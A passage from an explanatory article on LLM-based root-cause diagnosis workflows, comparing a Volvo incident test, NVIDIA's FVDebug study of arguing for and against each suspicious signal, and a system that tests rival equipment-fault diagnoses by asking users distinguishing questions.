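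Separating the theory accounts for little of the extra cost. Seegers and colleagues point out that it takes one additional agent run, and only on tickets that contain a guess. Most of the money goes to the other analysts and to merging their work. A much cheaper design, at roughly $2 per incident, would run the single agent twice, once with the original ticket and once with the neutral version, and show both sets of hypotheses to an engineer. This would keep the theory available for cases like C09 and give the agent a chance to avoid fixating on it in cases like C02, but nobody has tested the design on these incidents.

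### Requiring the case against each cause

The workflow also requires analysts to list evidence against their own hypotheses. The Volvo test doesn't measure the effect of this rule separately, but a study of hardware design tests a similar rule on its own. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at NVIDIA that looks for the cause when a chip design fails a formal check. For each signal that might be involved, a model must argue both for and against the signal being suspicious before it reaches a conclusion. To test this instruction, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary request to find suspicious behaviour.

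| Result on 38 failures | For and against | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed fix works | 71.1% | 63.2% |
| One of five proposed fixes works | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Quality of the best hypothesis (maximum 1) | 0.956 | 0.953 |

When the system argued both sides, its first proposed fix worked for three more of the 38 failures, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguing both sides did not lead to better explanations, as the best hypothesis was about equally good either way. The success rate was also about the same when the system could propose five fixes. If the gain in first fixes is real, a rule to argue both sides would suit a case like C02, where the workflow had found the right explanation but ranked it too low.

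The same technique can also challenge a cause after a system has chosen it. For example, to find a mistake in an agent's long record of actions, a model can pick the step it thinks was decisive, then argue for and against that step and the few around it. Comparing specific alternatives may make the model less likely to defend its first choice automatically, but it can't help if the real mistake is outside those steps.

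Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, apply the idea to conversations about broken equipment. Their system treats a user's suspected cause as one more hypothesis to test. One part diagnoses the fault from the dialogue alone, without access to the weighted list of competing causes that another part maintains. When the two parts reach different diagnoses, the system asks the user a question that should distinguish between them.

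One of their examples is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. The two diagnoses might be a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor, the part that helps the motor begin to turn. The system can ask whether the motor hums or is silent when it fails to start. A hum means power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely but doesn't prove that the capacitor is at fault.

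When the two diagnoses agree but a specific rival cause remains untested, the system looks for an observation that could support the rival over the agreed cause. If the user answers "I don't know", the rival stays open. The Volvo workflow uses agreement to move a hypothesis up the list, whereas this system requires further evidence before it accepts the agreed cause. Both diagnoses come from the same model, so they could agree for the same wrong reason, and a question to the user may reveal a fact that both missed.
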